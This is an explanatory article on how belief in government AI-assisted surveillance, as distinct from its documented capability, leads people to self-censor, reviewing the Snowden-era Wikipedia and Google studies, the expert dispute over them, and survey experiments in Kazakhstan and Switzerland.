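# Perceived and actual AI surveillance by governments, and how each silences people

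## How belief in surveillance differs from surveillance itself

Governments use artificial intelligence to match faces on camera to photographs on file, and to sort more posts, messages and travel records than human analysts could. Few people who live under these systems know how well they work, so they decide what is safe to say based on news reports, official boasts, rumour and what happened to a neighbour. A person may fall silent because the authorities found and punished them, or because they believe the authorities would, which can happen even if the system doesn't work.

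A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or activity because they fear the possible consequences. The definition is limited to lawful conduct because policing is meant to discourage crime. The most common form is self-censorship, in which people withhold or change what they would otherwise say, but staying away from a legal march is also an example. The term comes from American law. According to *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022), the legal scholar Paul Freund first used it in 1951, and the US Supreme Court took up the idea over the next two decades as it struck down sweeping anti-communist statutes. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 libel case, the Court reasoned that critics of officials would withhold even true statements if they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying.

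### Capability, belief and the four steps of monitoring

Documented capability is what a monitoring system can do, as shown by records, tests, court evidence, leaks or observed use. Perceived capability is what people believe it can do, whether or not they are right. A seller's claim can increase perceived capability without adding to documented capability. For example, the American company Clearview AI advertised that its software could identify anyone from a single photograph with 98.6% accuracy. That figure shapes the beliefs of people who read it even before a test or a record of use confirms it, but only that confirmation makes it documented capability.

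Monitoring has four steps: collecting data, identifying the person, interpreting what they did, and acting on it. A system may do one step well and the next badly. For example, a bank records every card purchase to the second and knows whose card paid. When a customer buys a train ticket on holiday, the bank's fraud software may classify the purchase as theft and immediately block the card. The bank has the right data and the right customer, but it has misinterpreted the purchase. The customer is a false positive, a harmless person or message that a system flags as a threat.

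Collecting data also became cheap before interpreting it did. *Materiality and Risk in the Age of Pervasive AI Sensors* (Stewart, Moss and colleagues, 2024) describes a long period in which billions of connected sensors gathered data but could not interpret it, until machine learning began to run on or near the devices. A resident who knows that there is a camera on every corner therefore still knows little about what anyone can do with the footage.

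In August 2020, dozens of police officers in New York surrounded the apartment of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist, over his use of a megaphone at a protest months earlier. Penney (2026) reports in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to his book *Chilling Effects*, that video showed officers outside the door studying a face-identification report with a photograph from Ingram's public Instagram account. The police later confirmed that they had used face recognition, but gave no details. The charges did not hold up, but the fear produced by this documented capability outlasted the case, and Ingram cut back his campaigning and turned down work.

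### A rule for deciding whether to speak

Fear of this sort fits a simple decision rule. A person speaks if the value of speaking exceeds the believed chance of being caught and punished, multiplied by the cost of the punishment:

V > p × C

V is the value of speaking to the person, C is the harm punishment would do them, and p is their own estimate of the chance of being punished. If V is 10 and C is 1,000, the person will speak as long as p is below V/C, which is 1%.

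If the real chance is 0.2% but the person believes it is 5%, they expect a loss of 50 from speaking, which exceeds the value of 10, so they keep quiet. The true expected loss is only 2, so their silence gives up a net gain of 8. If the two figures are swapped, the person expects a loss of 2 and speaks, while the true expected loss is 50. They take a risk they would have refused had they known of it, with a net expected loss of 40. With these numbers, too little fear harms an individual five times as much as too much, although excessive fear may well affect far more people.

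The real p never entered the decision. Belief governs who stays silent, and reality governs who gets caught.

The four steps suggest how the two figures can differ so much. In a hypothetical city, software collects every post, officials can identify the writer of 80% of the critical ones, the software flags 5% of those, and the police act on 5% of the flags. The chance that a critical post leads to police action is then 1 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.2%. A resident who knows only that the software collects every post may guess that officials can identify every writer, that the software flags half of all critical posts, and that the police act on 10% of the flags, which gives 5%. The resident is right about collection, so the whole difference comes from the later steps, which are harder to see from outside.

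Strictly, p should be the extra risk that speaking adds to the risk of staying quiet. If a system interprets badly and its false positives fall more or less at random, silent people run nearly the same risk as speakers, so staying quiet makes them little safer. Bad interpretation can therefore make a system more dangerous to everyone while giving a well-informed person less reason to keep quiet.

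### Whether beliefs follow reality

People's beliefs about surveillance might still match the real chance of being watched closely enough that the distinction makes little practical difference. Criminologists have tested whether beliefs match reality for ordinary crime, because harsher punishment can deter only people who notice it. In *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005) interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States by telephone. They asked how certain, severe and swift punishment was in the respondent's own county for homicide, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary, and compared the answers with official data on punishment over the same ten years. If beliefs matched reality, people in harsher counties would expect harsher punishment.

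People's perceptions of punishment mostly did not track actual punishment levels. Five measures of punishment for each of four crimes gave 20 estimates of the link. Seventeen did not differ significantly from zero, two were positive, as deterrence theory requires, and one was negative. This is close to what we would expect if there were no relationship, since chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 at the conventional 5% threshold. Experience with crime did not help either, as criminals and non-criminals did not differ in how they perceived the risk, according to *Gary Kleck*, a summary of the work by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance.

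*Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) found that 1,500 respondents in 54 urban counties ranked risks in a different order from the official figures. It was testing a possible defence of the theory, that people are poor at putting numbers on risks but good at ranking them. A 2016 article, *Arrested Development*, reported that several earlier tests had also found no link between objective and believed risk.

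These studies concern burglary and robbery, which most respondents had no plans to commit, so they had little reason to learn the risks. A dissident who has seen friends arrested has far more reason to learn them. The comparison between counties also shows only that beliefs do not rise and fall with local practice, not whether people guess too high or too low overall. Still, arrests and sentences leave public records, while surveillance programmes are usually secret. People therefore have less information to correct mistaken beliefs about surveillance, and are unlikely to judge it more accurately than they judge punishment.

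### Four combinations, and the panopticon

If belief and capability can vary separately, there are four possible situations.

| | Low capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|
| **High belief** | People stay silent without need | People stay silent, and those who speak run a real risk |
| **Low belief** | People speak, and the authorities catch few of them | People speak, and the authorities catch many of them |

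The upper two cells are hard to tell apart, both for outsiders and for the people living there. In both, few people speak, so the authorities punish few, and a low number of arrests does not prove that the system is weak. Since hardly anyone tests the system, hardly anyone discovers that it would have missed them, and the belief that it would catch them can survive for years without evidence. A government may benefit from being thought all-seeing when it is not, a gain that the researchers Anastasopoulos and Lian call a panopticon bluff.

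In the late eighteenth century the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon, a prison with a ring of cells around a central tower, lit so that an inspector in the tower could see into every cell but the prisoners could not see the inspector. One person cannot watch hundreds of cells at once, but no prisoner could know when they were being watched, so each would have to behave as though they always were. The French philosopher Michel Foucault, in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), took the building as a model of how modern institutions exercise power, because people who know that they may be visible at any moment supervise and discipline themselves. In the terms of the decision rule, the tower raises believed p at almost no expense. The comparison with digital monitoring is limited, because each prisoner sits alone in a known cell and is therefore already identified, and a human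 inspector interprets what the prisoner does. Identification and interpretation are two of the steps at which automated systems can fail.

The US Supreme Court has twice declined to treat belief in surveillance as an injury in itself. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), plaintiffs objected that the US Army's monitoring of domestic political groups during the Vietnam War inhibited their speech. The Court dismissed the case, holding that a "subjective 'chill'" cannot substitute for specific objective harm or the threat of it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), it ruled against lawyers and journalists who could not show that the government had intercepted their calls or was likely to. *Chill*, a 2026 law article, points out that no plaintiff could meet that standard, because the National Security Agency does not tell people when it intercepts their communications. It also argues that the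 Court overlooked the plaintiffs' actual complaint, which was that they had already given up protected conversations, whether or not anyone was listening. That seems right as a description of the harm. The Court wanted evidence that the government had used its surveillance capability against a particular person, but the plaintiffs were describing how their belief in that capability had affected them.

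### Fear of punishment or conformity

The idea that people weigh the risk of speaking comes from an older account of chilling effects, which the legal scholar Frederick Schauer set out in 1978. He called the theory of the chilling effect a branch of decision theory. In his account, even people whose words are legal must consider vague statutes, fallible courts and the cost of a defence, and they stay silent if the combined risk is too high.

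Jonathon Penney, a Canadian law professor, thinks this account is largely mistaken. He argues that people often know too little about the law to weigh its penalties, that experiments show them deciding in other ways, and that studies of deterrence find modest to negligible effects. He adds that the account cannot explain silence where no penalty exists, as when readers turned away from Wikipedia articles on terrorism after the Snowden disclosures.

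Penney instead proposes conformity as the explanation. People who are unsure of their situation follow what others do or expect. His evidence includes a 1930s experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary but appeared to move because of an optical illusion. People gave widely differing answers when alone, but their answers converged in groups of three, and they kept to the group's answer when Sherif later tested them alone again. Penney reasons that uncertainty about surveillance works in the same way. Kaminski and Witnov (2015), in *The Conforming Effect*, had already argued that watched people adjust to what they take to be the group's norms, even without realizing it.

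Penney's 2026 book, *Chilling Effects: Repression, Conformity, and Power in the Digital Age*, names four factors that strengthen the chilling effect: observation, uncertainty, how personal the threat is, and the power and authority of whoever makes it. In *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Penney compared the response to shifting in an airplane seat when a stranger reads over one's shoulder, which people do even though they face no penalty.

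The two accounts overlap more than this contrast suggests. A personal threat raises the believed chance of punishment, so the older theory also predicts that targeted people will fall silent first. Schauer also treated uncertainty as central. In the same interview, Penney said that people avoid sensitive pages because they might end up on a list or in a data leak. People fear these consequences and believe they have some chance of happening, so the rule can include them if C covers more than fines and prison. Much of Penney's case against deterrence also comes from research on offenders, who may respond to risk differently from law-abiding people deciding whether to speak.

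The rule cannot explain why people would respond when they believe that nobody is watching. In some experiments, participants behaved more honestly or generously in front of a picture of eyes, though they knew it was only a picture. Penney acknowledges that later studies and a meta-analysis cast doubt on this finding in some settings, so this part of his theory has weaker support than the general claim that people conform when unsure.

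If fear of punishment silences people, credible evidence that the real chance is 0.2% should bring them back above the threshold for speaking. If conformity silences them, the same evidence may change little as long as everyone else stays quiet. Under the fear account, watched people should stay silent or, at most, soften their words, whereas Penney expects them to say whatever their group seems to want. That may be praise for the government or, in a group whose norm is hostility, speech more extreme than they would have chosen alone.

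## The Snowden disclosures of 2013

On 6 June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. The first stories described the bulk collection of Americans' phone records and a programme called PRISM, which drew data from nine internet companies, including Google, Facebook and Apple. Later stories covered emails, online chats and browsing histories.

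The programmes had already been running for years, so the government could do about as much in July 2013 as it could in May, but public belief about surveillance changed almost overnight. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016), an article about Wikipedia, cites a 2014 Pew Research Center survey in which 87% of American adults had heard at least something about the government's collection of calls and emails, and 43% had heard a lot. In the decision rule, believed p rose while real p stayed roughly the same. Researchers can seldom study the two separately, because governments often expand surveillance and publicise it at the same time.

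### What PRISM did

The *Post* first reported that the NSA and the FBI were tapping directly into the companies' central servers. A leaked NSA slide did describe collection "directly from the servers," which would mean that an analyst could pull up any user's messages without the company's involvement. The companies denied giving the agency direct access, and the *Post* soon revised its story. It added that another classified document described instructions sent to equipment at company-controlled locations, rather than to the servers themselves.

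In July 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog within the executive branch, described how PRISM worked. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government chooses a foreigner abroad as a target and sends an identifier, such as an email address, to the company that provides the account. The company must then by law hand over the communications to and from that address.

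Penney's 2026 introduction, *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, still describes PRISM as tapping directly into the main servers of the nine companies, although that early account was later corrected.

The correction of the "direct access" claim might, however, have led some people to underestimate the programme. Eddington (2026), a critic of the programme at the Cato Institute, cites figures from the board's 2023 review and other records in the commentary *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*. Section 702 surveillance had 246,073 targets in 2022, more than twice as many as in 2013. The government also collects the messages of Americans who write to those targets, and it has declined to estimate how many. In 2021 the FBI ran up to 3.4 million warrantless searches of the resulting databases for Americans' communications, and the people it searched for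 included protesters, journalists and members of Congress. The early reports overstated how freely the NSA could collect data, but they included little about what officials could do with an American's messages after collecting them.

Wikipedia's readers probably had more reason to fear a second programme, Upstream, than PRISM, because Wikipedia was not among PRISM's nine companies. Upstream took communications from the cables that carry internet traffic. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA over Upstream in 2015, alleging that the agency searched the contents of nearly all international text-based communications passing through those cables. A leaked slide also named Wikipedia as a site of interest. A federal court nevertheless ruled in December 2019 that Wikimedia had not presented enough evidence that the NSA was monitoring its communications, according to the Civil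 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in February 2023, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*. It is therefore uncertain from the public record whether the NSA could monitor Wikipedia's readers. Penney knew of no evidence that anyone had been prosecuted for what they read on the site.

### Views of 48 Wikipedia articles

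Penney asked whether people read less about terrorism on Wikipedia after the leaks. To avoid picking the topics himself, he took them from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. He did not assume that readers knew of the list. He used its terrorism category because officials had defended the surveillance as a measure against terrorism. Forty-eight keywords, including "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "Hamas", had a suitable article in English. Penney added up the articles' page views for each month from January 2012 to August 2014, more than 81 million in all.

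The simplest comparison is between the averages before and after the leaks. The articles drew about 2.78 million views a month before June 2013 and 2.25 million afterwards, a fall of 19%. An average can mislead, however, if reading was already rising or falling. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, a method that looks for a break in a run of measurements at a known date. The researcher fits one straight line to the months before the event and another to the months after it, then asks two things: whether the second line starts lower than the first one ended, and whether it slopes differently. The model is

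views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since + error

Here, a is the starting level and b is the monthly growth before June 2013. "After" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, so c measures the sudden jump or drop. "Months since" counts the months from June 2013, and d is the change in monthly growth. If b is 40,000 and d is −65,000, views grew by 40,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by 25,000 a month afterward.

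In the model of all 48 articles, views dropped suddenly by 995,085, about a third of May's total, but the slope did not change significantly. Fighting between Israel and Hamas in Gaza distorted this result. Views of the Hamas article, which averaged about 72,000 in other months, rose to 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014. When Penney removed that article, the drop shrank to 693,617 views, or 24%, and the slope reversed from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000. Excluding traffic caused by a war is reasonable in a study of surveillance, but the evidence for a lasting decline then depends on whether one article is included.

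Penney then repeated the analysis on the most sensitive articles and on groups that he expected the leaks to leave alone.

| Articles | Drop in June 2013 | Later trend |
|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | 34% | No significant change |
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | 24% | Growth turned to decline |
| 30 most sensitive on terrorism | 26% | Growth turned to decline |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related topics | 19%, or 7% after a correction | No significant change |
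| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges and airports | 2% | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | No significant change |

He also checked 26 of the site's most popular articles, such as those on Google and *Breaking Bad*, and found no significant effect.

English Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its views in the same month, so the leaks can't explain the whole fall in reading about terrorism. Subtracting that general fall from the 26% drop in the most sensitive group of articles leaves 11 percentage points, a better guide to the size of any chilling effect than the larger figures. Eddington's commentary, for instance, reports a lasting 20% drop without mentioning the general decline.

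The comparison with security articles is less clear than Penney's text suggests. His results table gives their 19% drop a p-value of 0.010, which is significant by the usual standard, though he calls the drop statistically insignificant. It becomes small and insignificant only after he corrects for the similarity between neighbouring months, while the drop for the terrorism articles stays at 25%. The security articles also include those on the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security. News about spying may have drawn readers to them in June, hiding a general fall.

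*Recent research* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newsletter, The Signpost, praised Penney's paper for carefully justifying its data and checking its results. Penney later became Wikimedia's unpaid expert witness in its lawsuit, and the Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to respond to him. Salzberg was more critical of the paper than the review had been.

### Whether the leaks caused the drop

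Penney told the court in the *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018) that public awareness of NSA surveillance was "highly likely" to have had a large chilling effect on Wikipedia's users. Salzberg replied in the *Salzberg Declaration* (2019) that Penney's model could hardly have found anything else, because it allows for one change, in June 2013, and so will attribute to that month a movement that began earlier or had several causes.

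Salzberg's most serious objection, in his *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), was that views of the 48 articles peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the Snowden disclosures began. After two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon on 15 April, readers looked up articles such as "improvised explosive device" and "car bomb". Two days later, a fertilizer plant exploded in West, Texas, which is another likely reason for that month's jump in views of "ammonium nitrate".

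A spike like this can produce a false result. Suppose an article gets 100 views a month for four months, 150 in the fifth because of a news story, and 100 again in the sixth. A straight line fitted to the first five months rises by 10 views a month and predicts 140 for the sixth. The method would then show a drop of 40 views, or 29%, although readership had only returned to normal. Penney had 17 months of data from before the leaks, which reduces the effect of one spike but does not remove it.

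The fall in May is weaker evidence against him than it first appears, though. By Penney's coefficients, the trend for the 47 articles without Hamas was about 2.99 million views in May 2013. The actual count was 2.89 million, only about 3% lower, compared with an estimated drop of 24% in June. The May fall was mostly a return to trend after a spike in April, and views then fell well below trend in June. The Boston bombing can explain why April was high and why the trend line is somewhat too steep, but it is harder to see how it explains such a large fall in June.

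Summer explains some of the drop in traffic. A Wikimedia employee testified that traffic tends to dip when students are out of school, and Salzberg found statistically significant seasonal changes in the data. According to Salzberg, Penney answered that he had more than a year of data on each side of the leaks and no reason to expect large seasonal effects on these pages. This reply is not convincing, because the model has no term for the season and the data before the leaks include only one earlier June. The fall across Wikipedia as a whole probably captures part of the summer dip, which is another reason to prefer the 11 points to the 26%. However, traffic to the terrorism articles might fall further in summer than traffic to the average page, because students often write essays about terrorism.

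Penney's counts also left out people reading on phones. Mobile views grew from 12% of Wikipedia's traffic in January 2012 to 32% in August 2014. If total views had stayed the same, this shift alone would have cut views from computers by 23%. Because the shift would have lowered the count gradually, both before and after the leaks, it can't easily explain a sudden drop, but it does make the later decline less trustworthy.

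The two experts also disagreed about adding the articles' views together. Salzberg plotted all 48 articles separately and saw no common rise and fall. He argued that the total hid real differences between articles and made the result look more certain than it was. Penney replied in the *Second Penney Declaration* (2019) that most studies of this kind analyse totals, and that the scale of Salzberg's chart, which ran to 600,000 views, made most of the smaller articles invisible. Both points are fair, because a few popular pages can move a total, and a chart on which most lines lie flat along the bottom cannot show whether views of those articles fell.

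Penney also tested other months as the breaking point and concluded that June fitted best. Salzberg objected that many of the 48 models were duplicates, because models of total and average views are the same model in different units, and that the sets of articles overlapped heavily. More importantly, the test compared June only with neighbouring months, and never with a model that included the bombing or the season. Salzberg offered no such model either, saying that he was only showing the flaws in Penney's, so neither expert produced an estimate that accounts for everything they argued about.

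Penney's data source published daily page views, which might have resolved more of the uncertainty. A sudden drop on 6 June would be much harder to attribute to students' holidays than a low total for the whole month. The evidence favours some immediate fall in reading beyond the general decline, but it does not support a precise figure.

### What readers believed

Penney's page-view data do not show who stopped reading, which countries readers were in, how many people were behind the views, or what anyone believed about the NSA. A person who left Wikipedia may also have read the same facts on another site.

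To measure people's beliefs more directly, Penney paid 415 people recruited online to answer questions about the topics on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). They gave an average of 1.95 when asked whether they would get into trouble if the government found out that they had looked up the topic, and 2.62 when asked whether they would avoid the topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Penney takes the higher second figure as a sign that awareness of surveillance makes people avoid such topics. The raters did think avoidance was more likely than trouble, but 2.62 is still below the middle of the scale, so on average they thought avoidance unlikely.

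The ratings varied widely because the keywords were so varied. "Improvised explosive device" scored 3.46 for avoidance and "Nigeria" 2.07. Including Nigeria, pirates and nationalism among the sensitive topics would tend to make a real chilling effect look smaller, so Penney had good reason to analyze the 30 most sensitive articles separately. However, these were also the articles on weapons and attacks, so they were the most exposed to the news from Boston.

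The low rating for trouble does not necessarily count against a chilling effect. Someone looking up a dirty bomb out of idle curiosity gains very little, so under the decision rule even a slight worry could stop them. Readership during the two wars in Gaza fits this account, since many more people read the Hamas article when they had a strong reason to want the information. Penney suggests that their interest may have overridden their fear, or that the wars brought in new readers who worried less about surveillance. His data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

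Salzberg also wrote that even if the leaks did cause the drop, nothing shows that readers were reacting to Upstream rather than to other programmes or inaccurate press reports. This was a problem for Wikimedia, because its lawsuit concerned only Upstream. But it helps make the case useful for studying perceived capability, because a reader who avoided an article over the NSA's supposed "direct access" lost just as much as one who avoided it with an accurate understanding of the law.

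### Searches on Google

Penney had adapted his design from an earlier study of Google searches by Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, and Alex Marthews of the non-profit Digital Fourth. They took search terms from the same government list. According to the 2014 abstract, as reported by The Living Library, they followed 282 terms in 11 countries and had independent raters judge how sensitive each one was. A later version covered the United States and 40 of its trading partners. Popular search terms served as a rough control group, since people had no reason to hide searching for them.

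Marthews and Tucker found that searches for terms likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by about 5% in the working paper and 4% in the version published in 2017. Tucker had seen good reasons to expect no change, including that the revelations might not interest many people, as she wrote in a note that Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. According to Priceonomics, users abroad also cut back on personally embarrassing searches, such as "escorts", but Americans did not.

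The press greatly overstated the change in Americans' searches. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat, called it "a wild exaggeration" to report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. It described the change as small but definite, and noted that the total volume of searches had kept rising.

This study compares many countries and different kinds of search, which gives it an advantage over Penney's, because a school holiday or a bombing in Boston is unlikely to affect dozens of countries in the same way. Its data are cruder, though. Google publishes each term's popularity as a share of all searches, scaled from 0 to 100, so the researchers could not count how many searches disappeared. The effect may also be fragile. Salzberg noted that when Marthews and Tucker adjusted for additional variables in one analysis, the effect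 shrank and lost statistical significance.

People who stopped searching for a term on Google may have used another search engine instead. Penney lists this possibility among the study's limits. Someone who moves to a private search engine because of surveillance has changed their behaviour but has not given up the search, so this is not a chilling effect in the strict sense. If many people moved, the fall in Google searches overstates how much lawful inquiry was lost, though it still reflects a change in belief.

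Surveys suggest that some people hid what they did online and others avoided certain topics. In a Pew survey from the winter of 2014–15, cited in Penney's 2018 declaration, 34% of the Americans who knew about the programmes said they had taken at least one step to hide information from the government, such as changing their privacy settings or avoiding certain words online. In an October 2013 survey of 520 American writers by PEN, an association that defends free expression, 16% said they had avoided searching for or visiting pages on controversial topics. Survey answers are more direct evidence of what people believe than page views are, but people tend to report more concern about privacy than their behaviour shows.

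### How long the effect lasted

The evidence for an immediate fall is stronger than the evidence for a lasting one. Penney's data end in August 2014, 14 months after the leaks, when views of the terrorism articles were still declining if the Hamas article was excluded. He wrote that the effect might be permanent but that his data could not confirm it. The version of Marthews and Tucker's study that he reviewed had data only up to December 2013. Penney also describes a study by Sören Preibusch, who tracked searches on Microsoft's Bing and use of the anonymous browser Tor from May 2013 to January 2014. Preibusch found that people changed their behaviour right after the leaks but that the changes "faded quickly".

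Salzberg extended the Wikipedia series to 2018. Penney pointed out that Salzberg's later counts at first included views from phones while the earlier ones did not. Salzberg then adjusted the earlier figures using the share of mobile traffic across the whole site, a correction he admitted was rough. After the adjustment, views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their 2012 to 2014 level, then dipped somewhat in mid-2017. This counts heavily against the permanent decline that Penney's trend line implied.

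Views could return to their old level because readers lost their fear, or because greater interest in terrorism outweighed a fear that remained. Salzberg's longer series has clear peaks around major terrorist attacks in the United States and Europe, when many people had new reasons to read about the subject.

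## Experiments and interviews on belief alone

News of the NSA's programmes reached most Americans within weeks, so Penney had no comparable group of readers who had missed it. Experimenters can create a comparison group by randomly choosing which participants to remind that the government may be watching. The state can monitor both groups equally, so any difference between their answers, beyond chance, comes from what people believe or have in mind.

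### The effect of a reminder

People in Kazakhstan have good reason to think the government can see what they do online. Most reach the internet through a phone, and the law requires them to register its SIM card with an identity document. In 2019 the government made users install a digital certificate that could decrypt traffic passing through the largest internet provider. The certificate was active for only about three weeks, but it showed people what the state could do. In January 2022 the authorities arrested thousands of people after mass protests, and hundreds died in the fighting.

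*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports an online survey of 5,025 people there in November 2023. A control group read only standard instructions. A surveillance group also read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, and a privacy group read that encryption would keep their answers confidential. All three groups judged whether four things were generally justified: joining protests for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, Russia's war in Ukraine, and working more than 50 hours a week. They could answer "justified", "not justified" or "prefer not to answer", and Karpa counted the last as self-censorship. Some people choose it because they have no opinion, but random assignment should spread them evenly across the groups.

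In the control group, 29% declined to answer the question about protests and 32% declined each of the two questions about Russia. The reminder raised refusals on these three political questions by an average of 3.3 percentage points, or about one respondent in 30. The rise was largest for protests, at about 4 points, and only that rise was clearly larger than chance would produce. The reminder did not change answers about working hours, which suggests that it did not just make people less cooperative in general.

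The missing answers seem to have come mainly from opponents of the war. The share calling the war unjustified was 4.2 points lower in the surveillance group than in the control group, while the share calling it justified was 0.9 points higher. Among people who gave an opinion, support for the war was therefore 40% in the surveillance group and 37% in the control group, even though random assignment should have given the two groups similar views. Part of that difference may be chance, but a pollster who counted only stated opinions would overestimate support for the war because some opponents had stayed silent.

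In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of dataveillance, the continuous, automated collection and analysis of the traces people leave online. They followed 827 German-speaking internet users in Switzerland for six weeks in 2023. Switzerland is a democracy with strong data protection law, and people there may worry about companies as much as about the state. Every three days, 19 times in total, each participant saw a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps, then answered questions. The researchers told participants the study was about reading news online.

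The version each person saw was randomized separately at every prompt. The notification and article had a 70% chance of mentioning data collection and a 30% chance of covering the same topic without mentioning it. For example, one version of an article reported a new abortion ban in some US states, while the other reported that women were deleting period-tracking apps because the data might be used against them under such a ban.

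Repeating the random draw lets researchers compare each person with themselves. Suppose a cautious participant rates her comfort at 2.0 after ordinary articles and 1.8 after articles on data collection, while a carefree one gives 4.0 and 3.8. Comparing the two people would mostly measure their temperaments, which put them 2 points apart, whereas each person's own answers show that comfort fell by 0.2 for both. Because every draw is random, a bad mood or a worrying week is no more likely to coincide with one version than the other.

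| What participants had to do | Effect of the version on data collection |
|---|---|
| Rate how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the topic online, from 1 to 5 | 0.17 points lower |
| Say whether they felt comfortable searching for sensitive information on the topic and, if so, paste a link they had found | Odds ratio of 0.87 |
| Answer a personal question, such as whether they had had a COVID vaccination, or say that they did not feel comfortable answering it online | Odds ratio of 0.77 |

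An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two situations. If 80 people in 100 would normally be comfortable searching, the odds are 4 to 1. A ratio of 0.87 lowers them to 3.48 to 1, or about 78 people in 100, which is a small change. From the same starting point, a ratio of 0.77 would leave between 75 and 76 people willing to answer the personal question, also a small change. Comfort with sharing opinions fell by 0.17 points, about half the amount by which women's comfort was lower than men's in the same study (0.36 points).

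The articles barely changed how watched people felt. Participants rated statements such as "My every move is watched online" from 1 to 5, and the article on data collection raised the average score, already about 3.7, by only 0.04. If comfort with sharing opinions fell only because people felt more watched, a one-point rise in feeling watched would have to lower comfort by more than four points, which is impossible because the comfort scale spans only four points.

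The articles therefore probably worked in other ways too. The story about period-tracking apps describes a specific harm, so it may raise C, the cost a reader expects in the decision rule, as well as p. Readers also learn from it that other women have already changed their behaviour, which could be enough to make them do the same, according to Penney's conformity account. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities. Festic and colleagues also left out two topics, online grooming and household electricity use, because those articles had not made people feel more watched. Leaving them out makes sense for a test of their theory, but it may make the average effect slightly larger than it would be across all 19 topics.

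### Who reacted

In Kazakhstan, most of the effect came from the third of respondents who followed foreign news. The reminder raised their refusals to answer by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 points among everyone else. Without the reminder, they were about 14 points less likely to decline a question than similar people who used only domestic media, and the reminder cut that gap to about 9 points.

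Karpa suggests that informed people know better which subjects are dangerous. The education result offers little support for this, since the effect was 3.9 points among people with higher education and 2.2 among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. "Foreign media" was also a broad category that included Russian channels, only about a third of which were openly in opposition. Karpa acknowledges that people who used only domestic media may instead have been so cautious already that a reminder could add little. Most of them still answered the questions, so more could have declined, but those frightened by surveillance may already have done so.

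Festic and colleagues found that women, older people and those with less education felt less comfortable sharing opinions to begin with, but found no sign that age, gender or education changed how much the articles lowered people's comfort. Reactions varied much more between individuals than between these groups, with estimated effects ranging from a fall of about 0.50 to a rise of about 0.17. A few participants apparently became more willing to speak, perhaps because they resented the threat to their freedom.

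### Reassurance and explanation

In Kazakhstan, the privacy group, which had been given reassurance, declined the political questions about as often as the control group. The difference of 0.3 points was well within chance.

Karpa suggests that people may react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, and concludes that privacy technology is not a solution to growing surveillance. This conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. Respondents read a sentence about encryption but had no tool they could use and test, and they had little reason to trust what they read. Karpa's survey company paid them through their phone numbers, which the law ties to their identities, and a pollster's promise does not bind the security services. Karpa notes that the privacy text may also have been less striking because it was closer to the ordinary instructions. The result shows that this promise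 did not encourage people to speak, but not whether they would have spoken if they had believed it.

Teaching people how data collection works could make them more afraid, because they learn how much others can record. Stubenvoll and Binder (2024), in *Is knowledge power?*, tested this in an online experiment with 500 Austrian students, most of them women. They taught some students facts about data collection and others practical ways to protect themselves. *Is knowledge power?* distinguishes between using technical means to reduce data collection and holding back from online services. Only the second is a chilling effect. According to Festic and colleagues, none of the lessons significantly changed the students' behaviour, and those who learned the facts held back less over time.

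The Swiss participants also received information about data collection, yet it made them less comfortable. The difference may be partly statistical, because an effect as small as the Swiss one is easy to miss when researchers compare different people, and Festic and colleagues had thousands of comparisons within the same people. If the Austrian students' comfort with sharing opinions had varied as much as that of the Swiss participants, a simple comparison of two groups of 250 would have detected a true difference of 0.17 only about a third of the time.

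The content may matter too. A lesson on how a system works may replace a vague fear with a clearer idea of what the system can and cannot do, while a news story about women deleting an app describes a danger to people like the reader. The studies also measured different things: Stubenvoll and Binder used browser histories, and a person may feel uneasy about a search but still make it. Students may also have known much of the material already. The two studies differ in too many ways to single out one explanation, but they give no reason to assume that accurate information about surveillance always chills people.

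### Guesses about what other people will do

So far, each person has been deciding alone, but a petition or protest depends on how many others join. Xu studied this in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, surveying 539 students at two Chinese universities in March 2019. The students filled in paper questionnaires on campus because an online survey about online monitoring might have made them cautious. To protect them, Xu asked about a dispute with a university rather than the state.

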